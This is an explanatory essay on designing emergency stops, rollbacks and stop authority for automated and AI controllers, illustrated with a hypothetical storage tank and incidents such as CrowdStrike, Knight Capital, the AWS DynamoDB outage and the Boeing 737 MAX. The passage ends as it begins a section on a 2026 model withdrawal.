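On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, reconstructs the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Equipment at both ends of the line kept trying to reconnect it, so the fault recurred and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's own protection cleared each fault correctly.

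Many of the data centres switched to backup power if the voltage dipped three times within a minute, and stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Losing demand can disrupt the grid as much as losing a power station. Generators keep supplying power that nobody is using, so frequency rises, and voltage rises because less power is flowing. In 2024 both stayed manageable, though operators had to disconnect some equipment to lower the voltage. NERC notes that the industry had planned for sudden losses of generation, but not for losses of demand on this scale.

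On 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in the same region, and about 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid, more than twice as much as in the earlier event. Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that this was the largest such event the regional grid operator, PJM, had experienced. According to the local utility's preliminary timeline, the first 2,970 megawatts dropped off within half a minute of the fault. This loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of data centres to disconnect about a minute later. The utility's zone lost 22 percent of its load.

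PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and says the grid suffered no significant reliability impacts. But the second wave shows how protective stops can trigger one another. Each data centre was protecting its own equipment, and its operators had little reason to think that disconnecting their site would affect the grid.

### A burning train in a tunnel

In November 2000, a fire broke out on a mountain railway train at Kaprun, Austria. It burned through the hydraulic lines, and the loss of pressure automatically stopped the train inside a tunnel. The fire and smoke killed 155 people. Stopping there was the wrong response to the fire, but it wasn't the only cause of the deaths. The train's doors and the draught up the steep tunnel also made escape harder.

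A passenger who pulls an alarm can cause the same problem. A train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour would carry everyone through a five-kilometre tunnel in less than four minutes. If it stopped halfway, passengers walking at one metre a second would need about 42 minutes to get out.

European technical rules for trains let the driver choose where to stop after someone pulls the alarm, unless the train is leaving a platform, in which case the brakes come on at once. Elsewhere, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the train brakes automatically, and can override that braking at any time. This lets an alert driver take a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping, and the train still stops if the driver has collapsed.

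### How engineers make stops less harmful

The most common remedy for spurious trips is voting, in which several sensors are fitted and the system trips only when enough of them agree. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the spurious operation of one component from a spurious trip of the whole safety function, and voting keeps one faulty component from tripping the whole function. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the tank has three level switches, and the inlet closes when at least two of them indicate that the tank is too full.

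Suppose each switch gives a false signal 0.2 times a year, and engineers need a day to repair it. The three switches together give about 0.6 false signals a year. The chance that one of the other two also gives a false signal during the repair is about 0.0011. If the switches fail independently, the tank therefore has a false trip about once in 1,500 years.

Shared failures make the real figure worse, as they do for missed trips. The next table assumes that 5 percent of failures affect every switch, that each switch has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, and that each is tested once a year.

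| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real overfill | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.0044 | 0.2 |
| Two switches, either can trip | 0.0002 | 0.39 |
| Two switches, both must agree | 0.0085 | 0.01 |
| Three switches, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

With two switches, designers have to choose between reducing missed trips and reducing false ones. Three switches with a majority vote produce far fewer of both than a single switch. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* also identifies voting arrangements that lower both risks.

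If the level switch caused all the false trips, voting between switches would cut their cost from $200,000 to about $10,000 a year. The trip would then be worth keeping even with the safer controller, if the two extra switches cost less than $40,000 a year. Voting doesn't help if the false trips come from a faulty valve or a shared power supply.

Another remedy is to respond in stages. With the outlet blocked, the tank takes ten minutes to fill from 90 to 95 percent. If an independent device halved the inflow at 90 percent, operators would have 20 minutes to find the blockage before the trip shut the inlet. The upstream unit could also keep running, if it can operate at half speed.

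Texas now requires something similar of new large data centres. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) explains that they must "ride through" brief disturbances, meaning that they stay connected. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, set the limits according to how far the voltage moves and for how long. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) includes these:

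| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | none, the site may disconnect |
| 90% to 110% | indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

When the voltage falls to between 80 and 90 percent, a site may reduce its power in proportion, but it must return to 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds after the voltage recovers. The rules also forbid disconnecting because of a single instantaneous frequency reading. The site's protection must filter the signal or wait, so that a momentary error doesn't cause a trip.

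Each of the six dips in Virginia in 2024 was short enough that these rules would have required a site to stay connected if that dip had happened alone. The counting rule is just as easy to improve. No minute of that event contained more than four dips, so a limit of five per minute instead of three would have kept those sites on the grid, as long as their batteries could cover the extra dips.

The Texas rules took effect on 1 August 2026 but exempt sites that were already running by mid-November 2025. Technology companies say compliance could cost billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. In November, PJM (2026) proposed ride-through rules for sites of 50 megawatts or more. Existing sites would also have to meet them within about a year.

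National rules are slower. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the load losses, and it issued recommendations in September 2025. In May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven voluntary "essential actions" for grid companies. The federal energy regulator then ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent the regulator a proposal in November. According to PJM, the first phase will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027.

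Operators can also limit how many units stop together by giving sites different thresholds, so that one disturbance doesn't disconnect all of them, or by dividing a fleet into groups, so that one bad command reaches only part of it. NERC recommends agreeing in advance how fast large sites may reconnect after a stop, because 1,500 megawatts of demand coming back at once would disturb the grid again. Waymo similarly returned its cars to depots in waves.

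### A badly chosen stop, or no stop at all?

Most of these cases are arguments against a particular safe state or threshold. The Wuhan stoppage is a good reason to make robotaxis pull over if they still can, but not to remove their ability to stop. Texas still lets a data centre disconnect when the voltage could damage its equipment, and a European train still brakes if the driver doesn't respond to the alarm. If stopping later, more slowly or somewhere else would have avoided the harm, the engineers should redesign the stop.

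If every stopped state is worse than continuing with a controller that may be faulty, that is a reason to provide a fallback rather than to omit the stop. This is the case for an aircraft in flight, where pilots can disconnect the autopilot and fly the aircraft themselves.

In the other case, the stop would still cost more than it saves after engineers have improved it. Suppose the tank held water, and an overflow cost $50,000 to clean up. Even with the original controller, an automatic trip would save only about $5,000 a year, while false trips would cost $10,000 a year with three switches. The plant could reasonably do without the automatic trip, but it might still need the red button in case someone falls into the tank.

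## How does rollback work, and what can it not undo?

After operators stop a controller or hand the process to a fallback, they still have to fix the faulty program. If a recent update introduced the fault, the quickest repair is usually to restore the previous version. This works only if someone kept the right version and it still suits the plant.

### The steps of a rollback

Suppose the supplier of the tank's controller sends version 8 to a site with 50 such tanks, all running version 7. A careful site would do the following:

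1. Engineers record everything that determines the controller's behaviour as one numbered release. This includes the program, the model weights (the numbers a neural network has learned), the configuration, such as the target level, and the calibration, which converts a gauge's signal into a level.
2. Each tank's computer keeps version 7 in one storage area and writes version 8 to another. When the computer restarts, a small separate program called the bootloader checks that version 8 is complete and has a valid signature. If either check fails, it starts version 7.
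3. Five tanks run version 8 while the other 45 stay on version 7.
4. Before this trial starts, the engineers choose a measurement that will trigger a rollback, such as how often the level leaves its permitted band.
5. If the five tanks reach the trigger, operators bring them to a condition that version 7 can manage and restart the computers from the stored copy.
6. Someone checks that all five tanks are really running version 7, with the right settings, and that their levels are steady.

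A device can recover from invalid software in only two ways, according to *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), guidance from the internet standards body IETF. Its bootloader can select another valid copy already stored on the device, or fetch one. Fetching saves storage but needs a working network. A stored copy also protects against a power cut during the update, because the interrupted write damages only the copy that isn't in use. Moran advises against updating the bootloader itself, since a failed update could leave the device with no way to recover.

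The bootloader's check shows that the file is intact and comes from the supplier. An intact model can still overfill the tank, so the site also needs the trial and a carefully chosen trigger for rollback. Suppose that under version 7 each tank's level leaves its band about once in 30 days. Five tanks would then have 1.7 such excursions in ten days on average. If the site rolls back at five or more, a version that is no worse than the old one has a 3 percent chance of a needless rollback, and a version with four times as many excursions has a 79 percent chance of being rolled back. If the site instead runs the trial for 30 days and rolls back at ten excursions, the chance of rolling back the worse version rises to more than 99 percent, while the chance of a needless rollback stays at about 3 percent.

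Even a long trial in June can miss a fault that appears only in winter. Releasing a new version to a few tanks first mostly limits how many tanks it can affect before somebody notices a problem.

### What a learned controller adds

When engineers roll back a model, they have to restore the code that prepares its inputs together with its weights, because a neural network receives only a list of numbers, with nothing to indicate what they mean. Suppose the tank is 8 metres tall, and the site changed the gauge's output from percent to metres when it installed version 8. At 80 percent full, the gauge now gives 6.4. Version 7 treats that as 6.4 percent and opens the inlet, so the rollback causes an overfill even though version 7 was well tested.

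Such mismatches also occur in large, professionally run systems. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces a failure of the internet company's network to a change in database permissions that added entries to a file used by its bot-detection system. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, so the software failed (Prince, quoted in Willison, 2025).

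The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* discusses how an updated program should handle data that another version wrote. The program can remain compatible with the data, convert them, or at least reset them to default values. The same choice arises in a rollback, and a reset is riskier for a tank's controller than for an office computer. If technicians corrected the calibration of a drifting gauge in October and a rollback in November restores the settings from January, the gauge's error returns. A rollback should restore the program and the weights together, but it should usually keep a calibration that describes the present gauge.

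Some controllers also build up a memory as they run, such as an average of the last hour's inflow. Version 7 starts with that memory empty, or with values from the day it was switched off. Engineers can run it in the background for an hour before it takes over the valves.

Online learning, in which a controller keeps adjusting its weights while it operates, is harder to reverse because a model that passed its trial in March has changed every day since. A site can save a copy each night, but if it keeps 30 copies and the model began to go wrong six weeks ago, all 30 are affected. The site therefore also needs to keep the last validated copy, however old it is, and to switch off learning after a rollback, or the restored model may learn the same fault from the same data. For a tank of flammable liquid, it's probably better to train new models away from the plant and install them as separate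 releases.

### What stays changed

Rollback doesn't lower the tank's level, so version 7 may take over in a condition its trial didn't cover. Operators therefore have to close the inlet, or let a fallback bring the level down, before they restart version 7.

The equipment may also have changed. Suppose technicians fitted a larger inlet valve along with version 8, so that the valve now lets in 60 cubic metres an hour when half open, instead of 30. Version 7 would correct the rising level, but probably too late and too strongly, so the level would swing up and down. Moran describes a manifest, a signed file that accompanies each update and lists compatible devices. A manifest that identifies only the tank's computer would not show that the valve had changed. Someone has to retest version 7 after such a change or mark it as unusable. Otherwise, operators may not discover the problem until an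 emergency.

### Why secure devices refuse old versions

Rolling back to an old version also brings back its security flaws. Android's *Use Verified Boot* documentation describes how an attacker can exploit this. Even if the update process is secure, an attacker who briefly controls a device can install an older, more vulnerable version, restart into it, and use the old flaw to gain permanent control and disable updates. A signature check alone won't stop this, because the older version has a genuine signature.

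Devices prevent it by keeping a minimum version number. In Android's scheme, each copy of the software carries a number that developers raise when they fix security flaws. The device stores a minimum in memory that reveals any tampering, and refuses to start a copy whose number is lower. If the device raised the minimum as soon as an update arrived, it would have no way back from an update that didn't work. It therefore waits until the new copy has proved itself:

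| Stage | Stored minimum | Old copy (42) | New copy (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 42 | runs | not installed |
| New copy on trial | 42 | available as a fallback | runs |
| New copy marked successful, device restarted | 43 | refused | runs |

This works well for a phone, where the fault in a bad update often appears at once. A tank controller might start normally and only show a fault three weeks later, when the device would already reject the old copy. The plant can delay marking the new copy as successful until its trial is over, but attackers can still exploit the old flaw until then. Android suggests a similar compromise for systems that may need to go back later, setting the minimum version no higher than the oldest copy they may have to run.

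A better solution is to issue the old controller as a new release. The supplier combines version 7's weights with version 8's security fixes, signs the result and calls it version 9. The device accepts it as an upgrade and controls the tank as it did under version 7, without the old security flaw. Nobody has run this exact combination before, so the supplier should build and test it when it releases version 8, rather than waiting until the plant needs it. This won't help if the fault is in the security fixes.

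Downgrade protection is meant to prevent unauthorized rollbacks, but it can still allow authorized ones. IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft, includes a rising sequence number to stop malicious actors from reverting an update "against the policies of the relevant authority". NIST mentions a special rollback process that might require someone to be physically present, and says that a remote console doesn't count as presence. Requiring presence keeps out a remote attacker but not a rogue administrator, and someone may have to travel a long way to reach an unstaffed pumping station. Moran separates the roles, so that the software's author can't start an update directly and the device's operator decides whether to deploy it. A site could handle rollbacks the same way, with the supplier signing the earlier version and the plant deciding when to use it.

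### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

The security company CrowdStrike frequently sends its software on customers' Windows computers small files that specify which suspicious behaviour to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a file that crashed the computers that loaded it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

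CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 input fields, when the software on the computers supplied only 20. The tests and four earlier releases didn't expose the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never looked up the missing value. The new file was the first to require a particular value there, and the software read past the end of its list and crashed. The program that checked new files before release passed this one because it was also written for 21 inputs.

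CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that connected later, but many that had already crashed couldn't run long enough to download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart them, preferably on a wired network, which connects sooner than Wi-Fi. If a computer crashed again, someone had to repair it by hand and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. At 15 minutes each, repairing 1,000 computers would take 250 hours. More than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

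Two steps of the procedure were missing. First, CrowdStrike didn't release the file to a few machines before the rest. It did this for its main software, and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it treated these files as configuration data and sent them out much more freely. Second, the computers had no boot check that covered the file. If they had automatically restored the previous file after, say, three crashes, most would probably have recovered without help. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period and a possible rollback at each stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

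### Cloudflare: an outage caused by a kill switch

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) was gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability when it noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch, a function for quickly disabling a malfunctioning rule. The kill switch used a separate configuration system that reached every server within seconds.

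Cloudflare had used the switch several times before and had a standard procedure, which the engineers followed. But the company had never used the switch on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it look for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so it failed with an error.

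The change went out at 08:47 UTC, and automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Service returned quickly because the failing servers could still receive a new configuration, unlike the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. The limited-release step failed. Cloudflare was already reviewing its instant configuration system after an outage on 18 November that lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but it had not finished the changes it had promised.

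Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary on software reliability, still strongly favours kill switches. It argues that systems will eventually behave in unexpected ways, and that operators will then need as many ways as possible to change that behaviour. That seems right, and Cloudflare's record of earlier uses supports it. But a switch that has worked on many kinds of rule is still untested on any kind it hasn't been used on. For the tank, this means testing the stop with each pump, valve and operating mode, including rarely used modes such as cleaning.

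In its "Code Orange: Fail Small" plan, announced on 19 December, Cloudflare also decided that its software should respond to a corrupt configuration file by returning to a known good state or letting traffic through unchecked (Cloudflare (2025)). Letting traffic through is reasonable for a website, where the alternative is an error page. The equivalent on the tank would be leaving the inlet open, so a plant should copy only the return to a known good state.

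### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order system ran out of control for 45 minutes. An attempted rollback added to the damage, according to the US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it had also moved the part that counted completed trades and used the count to stop Power Peg, without retesting the rest of the function. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but they missed one of the eight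 servers, and no second person checked their work. The gradual installation couldn't reveal the problem, because the orders that would trigger it only began to arrive once the programme started.

When the orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the marker activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market with no signal that the incoming orders were complete. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. The incoming orders still carried the marker, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

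The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in unwanted sales, and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Like the tank's level, these positions remained after the software stopped.

Restoring the earlier version failed because it was safe only for orders without the marker. It had run without trouble in July because no order carried one. Going back to it would have been reasonable if Knight had first stopped accepting marked orders. Disconnecting the system from the market would have been simpler, and the SEC criticized Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

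Knight also had no working trigger. Its systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders. The SEC said a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

### AWS: automation that deleted the version in use

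AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, uses software to keep the network addresses of its database service DynamoDB up to date. One program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

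On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy of the program that updates DynamoDB's addresses in Northern Virginia ran unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, and it replaced a newer plan with a much older one. Another copy, which was clearing away old plans, then deleted this one while it was in use. This emptied the main address record at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and programs that tried to connect to the database could no longer find it.

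This was an accidental rollback. The software had a form of downgrade protection, but it checked the version at the start of the job instead of at the moment of writing. The clean-up then broke the second step of the procedure, which depends on keeping a working copy. It also left all three copies of the software unable to apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 am, a little over two and a half hours after the failure.

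Some systems that relied on the records stayed disrupted after the records were restored. The system that starts new virtual servers has to renew its connection to each physical machine every few minutes, and many of these connections had lapsed. When the database returned, the system began renewing so many at once that attempts expired before they finished, and it queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system from 4:14 am, but server launches didn't return to normal until 1:50 pm. AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 pm, about 14 and a half hours after it began. heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was among the services down for hours.

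AWS then disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. Rolling back to an earlier version would not have removed the fault, which had been in the design all along and appeared only with unlucky timing.

### How rollback differs from an emergency stop

An emergency stop can halt an overfill in progress, whereas a rollback is too slow. But the stop leaves version 8 installed, which could cause another overfill.

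Suppose version 8 causes a dangerous demand once a week, and the supplier needs ten weeks to correct it. The tank's automatic stop fails on about 0.9 percent of demands, even if it shares no faults with the controller. If the plant keeps running version 8, the stop has to work ten times, and the chance of an overflow is about 8.5 percent. If the plant goes back to version 7 after the first demand, the chance is about 0.9 percent, because the stop has to work only once. The plant could get a similar benefit by using its old control program for the ten weeks, if that program still works.

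Rollback can help with an old fault if a recent change exposed it. CrowdStrike's software had supplied too few inputs since February, and withdrawing the July file removed the trigger but left that defect in place. Cloudflare's reversal did the same for a mistake that was years old. Each company could remove the trigger because it had introduced it.

Rollback can't undo what happened in January. If every version of the controller learned from the same simulator, in which the gauge never sticks, version 7 will have the same fault. The plant then has to take the controller out of service, as AWS did with its automation, and run the tank some other way until someone has corrected the fault.

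## Who should hold the switch, and can they use it in time?

A plant also has to decide who may trigger its emergency stop. The choice depends partly on how quickly each candidate can notice a problem, understand it and act.

### A time budget for the tank

A person can serve as the stop if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{plant}} < t_{\text{hazard}}.$$

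The first four terms cover the time the person takes, $t_{\text{plant}}$ is the time the equipment takes to respond, and $t_{\text{hazard}}$ is the time from the first warning to the accident.

Suppose the 200-cubic-metre tank's outlet is blocked and an alarm sounds when the tank is 90 percent full. The next table compares it with the narrow vessel, which is 10 metres tall, fills at 0.02 metres a second and also has an alarm at 90 percent. The human times are illustrative.

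| Step | Tank | Narrow vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 min | 1 min |
| Work out what is wrong | 5 min | 5 min |
| Decide to stop | 2 min | 2 min |
| Walk to the button | 3 min | 3 min |
| Valve closes | 10 s | 60 s |
| **Total** | **11 min 10 s** | **12 min** |
| **Time until overflow** | **20 min** | **50 s** |

The tank's operator has almost nine minutes to spare, although the automatic trip at 95 percent would already have shut the inlet. On the narrow vessel, the operator is far too late. A lower alarm wouldn't help, because the level can rise 14.4 metres in 12 minutes, which is more than the height of the vessel, so only a trip can prevent the overflow.

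Typical response times are also a poor guide, because the slow responses cause the accidents. Suppose half the operators stop the tank filling within about 11 minutes, but one in six needs more than 18. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape common in such data, about one operator in eight would need more than 20 minutes, which is too long to prevent an overflow.

Without an alarm, noticing the blockage is the slowest step. Someone who walks past the tank once an hour has about an even chance of arriving within the first half hour after the blockage, which they must do to leave enough time for the other steps.

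A plant can respond faster by letting operators stop first and investigate afterwards. On the tank this saves seven minutes, and moving the button to the control room saves three more. It also causes more needless stops, so it is worthwhile for a storage tank but not for a refinery unit that is hard to restart. Designers of German nuclear plants assume that operators will need time to diagnose an accident, so they automate the protective actions a reactor needs during the first 30 minutes.

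### How a good controller makes people slower

An operator who no longer knows how the tank behaves may need more than the five minutes to work out what is wrong. Recent evidence that people lose such knowledge comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

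Pilots seem to lose understanding before they lose manual skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying held up fairly well, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble recognizing instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Operators of the tank will probably remember how to turn a valve by hand. Noticing that the gauge has stuck is harder, and it matters most when the controller is acting on false readings.

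An operator may also see evidence of a fault and still trust the controller, a tendency known as automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group graded about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience gave only partial protection, though the researchers planted the errors and real systems may err in more obvious ways.

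Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take over from an automated car. The average time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet and faster when the situation was urgent. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 550 metres in 20.

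Even these figures understate how long drivers need to regain steady control, because they usually measure only the time until the driver first brakes or steers. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most of the experiments also gave the driver a warning, which a controller relying on a stuck gauge would not do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a switch within reach

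The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, a certified automatic function pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, and the pilots had switches that could disconnect it.

The function, called MCAS, moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. It was meant to act when the nose pointed too high, but it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. Each activation could last about nine seconds. Pilots could counter it with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor's reading was still falsely high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

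On the Boeing 737 MAX, two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the stabilizer's motor. Boeing had left MCAS, the software that could move the stabilizer automatically, out of the pilots' manuals, reasoning that crews would recognize unwanted stabilizer movement and follow an existing checklist. According to the US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020), federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

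The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabilizer's movement without the other effects of a failed sensor. On the real flights, the crews had to find the stabilizer problem while the control column shook to warn of a stall and the instruments showed conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. MCAS also kept pausing, so the problem didn't look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots expected to move continuously.

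The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. A third pilot in the cockpit, who had no flying to do, reportedly helped them diagnose the problem. The next day's captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the cutout switches. He then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections didn't keep up with MCAS.

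The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the stabilizer was far out of position. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots couldn't move the stabilizer with the manual wheel. The switches had also cut power to their electric trim. They apparently turned the power back on to use it, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed less than half a minute later.

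On earlier 737s, pilots could disconnect the automatic trim and keep the electric trim, but on the MAX each of the two cutoff switches disconnected both. An emergency stop on the tank could have the same flaw if it cut power to everything, including a pump that could drain the tank. Designers therefore need to check whether the button stops the controller and what operators will need afterward.

US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. With these changes, safety depends much less on how quickly a pilot can find a switch.

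### Three Mile Island: stopping a protection that worked

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

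About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling system, and their training had taught them not to let it fill. They concluded that the system had too much water, when it was actually losing water. Within five minutes of the start, they had turned off one emergency pump and sharply reduced the flow from the others. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages.

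The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a backup valve. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped. President Carter's commission (1979) concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

These operators had plenty of time but needed a better understanding of what was happening. Someone new to the situation eventually provided it, as the third pilot seems to have done on the earlier Lion Air flight. After the accident, the US nuclear regulator told plants to keep the emergency water on until measurements showed that the coolant was safely below its boiling point. The regulator still requires manual controls for critical safety functions.

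The two cases suggest different rules for the controller and the protection. On the tank, anyone nearby should be able to take control away from the learned controller without explaining why. Disabling the level switch should require evidence from a measurement, such as a dipstick reading that contradicts the switch, and preferably a second person who hasn't spent the last hour working on the problem.

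### On-site staff, remote centres and suppliers

The person who can act fastest may not have the best view of the problem. The delays below are rough.

| Holder | What they can observe | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site operator | the equipment itself, including leaks and noise | seconds to minutes | may be absent, overloaded or in danger |
| Remote operations centre | readings and cameras from many sites | minutes | may misread the data or lose the connection |
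| Supplier | how the software behaves for many customers | hours | can stop many sites at once, and has commercial interests |
| Government | reports from companies and its own investigations | days or longer | acts broadly, far from the plant |

A remote stop is most useful where nobody is on site. In September 2010, a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, and the fire killed eight people. The pipeline company took 95 minutes to stop the gas because workers had to travel to the valves and close them by hand. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that automatic or remotely controlled valves would have stopped it considerably sooner.

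Operators at a remote centre also have to interpret their data correctly. Two months earlier, an Enbridge oil pipeline had burst near Marshall, Michigan. Controllers in Edmonton, Canada, could stop the pumps, but they mistook the pressure alarms for a harmless gap in the flow. They restarted the line twice, which pumped out 81 percent of the oil that escaped. They learned of the leak after 17 hours, when someone from a local gas company called.

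Outsiders can also hijack a remote stop. Trains in Poland brake automatically when they receive a three-tone radio signal. In August 2023, saboteurs broadcast the tones and halted about 20 trains near Szczecin. Nobody was hurt. The signal was unencrypted, so anyone with cheap equipment could send it. Authentication would have prevented this attack but would also make the stop harder to use for someone who has forgotten the password or lost the key. A local button doesn't need a password because a fence and a locked gate protect it.

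Suppliers can have their own reasons for stopping equipment. In November 2024, some solar inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid, stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the shutdown had come from China. It linked the episode to a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and the American supplier Sol-Ark, but couldn't determine how many inverters were affected. The episode is good evidence that a supplier-side stop existed and worked, but it gives little indication of how much damage one could do.

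Average stop rates can hide the damage from many plants stopping at once. Suppose a supplier can stop the controllers at 1,000 plants, and once in 100 years somebody misuses this power to stop them all. Each plant then has an average of 0.01 wrongful stops a year, far fewer than the 0.2 false trips a year from its own level switch. But the wrongful stops all happen on the same day, and if the plants supply the same region with water or fuel, there may be no spare capacity to replace them.

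A supplier still needs some way to act, because it may learn of a dangerous fault before any customer does. For the tank, the supplier could be allowed only to hand control to the local fallback, a few sites at a time, while the plant's staff decide whether to shut down. Nobody should be able to restart the tank remotely, because that could injure someone working on the pump.

### The June 2026 model withdrawal

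A controller may also depend on a hosted model, which runs on the AI company's servers and answers requests over the internet. The tank's controller is a small network on a local computer, but a supplier might one day replace it with a program that sends each decision to a large general-purpose model. Anyone who shut down that model would also disable the controller, perhaps without knowing that the tank exists.

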